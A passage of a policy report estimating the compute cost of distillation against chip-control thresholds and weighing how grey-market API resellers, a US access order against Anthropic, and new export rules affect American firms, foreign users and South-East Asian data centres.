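| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of MiniMax's collection | 21,000 | 28 hours |
| MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning | 258,000 | Two weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3's training | 2.8 million | Five months |
| Training a model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold | 110 million | 16 years |

Training on a rival's answers, known as distillation, takes far too little computing power for chip controls to prevent it. A company could do it several times a week and stay below the limit. The controls have much more effect on the pre-training that comes before distillation and the reinforcement learning that comes after it. Anthropic's claim about the controls is therefore right for a company's whole programme but not for the distillation step.

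Distillation also doesn't necessarily make chip controls pointless. Suppose distillation triples what a company can achieve with each chip, which is within the several-fold range that Epoch AI tentatively suggests. If a control then takes away half the company's chips, the company loses half of its effective computing, just as it would without distillation. Distillation narrows the gap, but each lost chip now removes three times as much effective computing. Ending distillation completely would reduce the company's effective computing by as much as taking away two-thirds of its chips. These figures depend on patchy evidence and on the assumption that copied text helps equally at every scale.

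Tighter chip controls might also lead to more distillation, because a company that can't rent enough chips has more reason to pay for another company's computing through an API. Anthropic and OpenAI could check their records for such an increase after February 2027, when the deadline for existing data centres has passed.

Uren thinks the grey market would adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. When providers demanded identity checks, agents travelled to low-income countries and recruited real people to pass them. The transfer stations' low prices also support this view, since customers in China would probably pay more than the official price for Claude if the barriers worked well. But stolen cards and shared subscriptions explain some of the discount, so the price is a poor measure of how hard access is to arrange.

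In November, Reuters' sources partly blamed safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5, which is a little evidence against his view. A restriction may slow a developer down by making large-scale collection unreliable, even if individual programmers can still get through.

### Costs to American companies and foreign users

The order to Anthropic mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with hacking or China. Customers everywhere lost access to Fable for almost three weeks. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the models, including systems that automatically switch to the newest version, and to identify which foreign employees and contractors could access the models. A company that moved to another model might have to test its products again. If such orders became common, an American employer would need to know the nationality of everyone who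 used its software.

Foreign customers saw the risk of depending on American AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI. An order meant to protect American technology could therefore push customers towards open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, because those models keep working whatever a government decides.

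The November rule hurts data centres in South-East Asia. The Business Times reports that some Asian operators have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia plans to warn data centres about companies on US blacklists. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore and Thailand, both American partners, now face a licence requirement that Germany and Japan do not.

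Washington also needs such countries' help against distillation, because many resellers and their accounts are outside China. The State Department asked for it in April, but no ally appears to have announced restrictions of its own. A government could agree that using false accounts is wrong and still hesitate to enforce an American company's ban on training competing models, especially if its own developers train on American models' answers.
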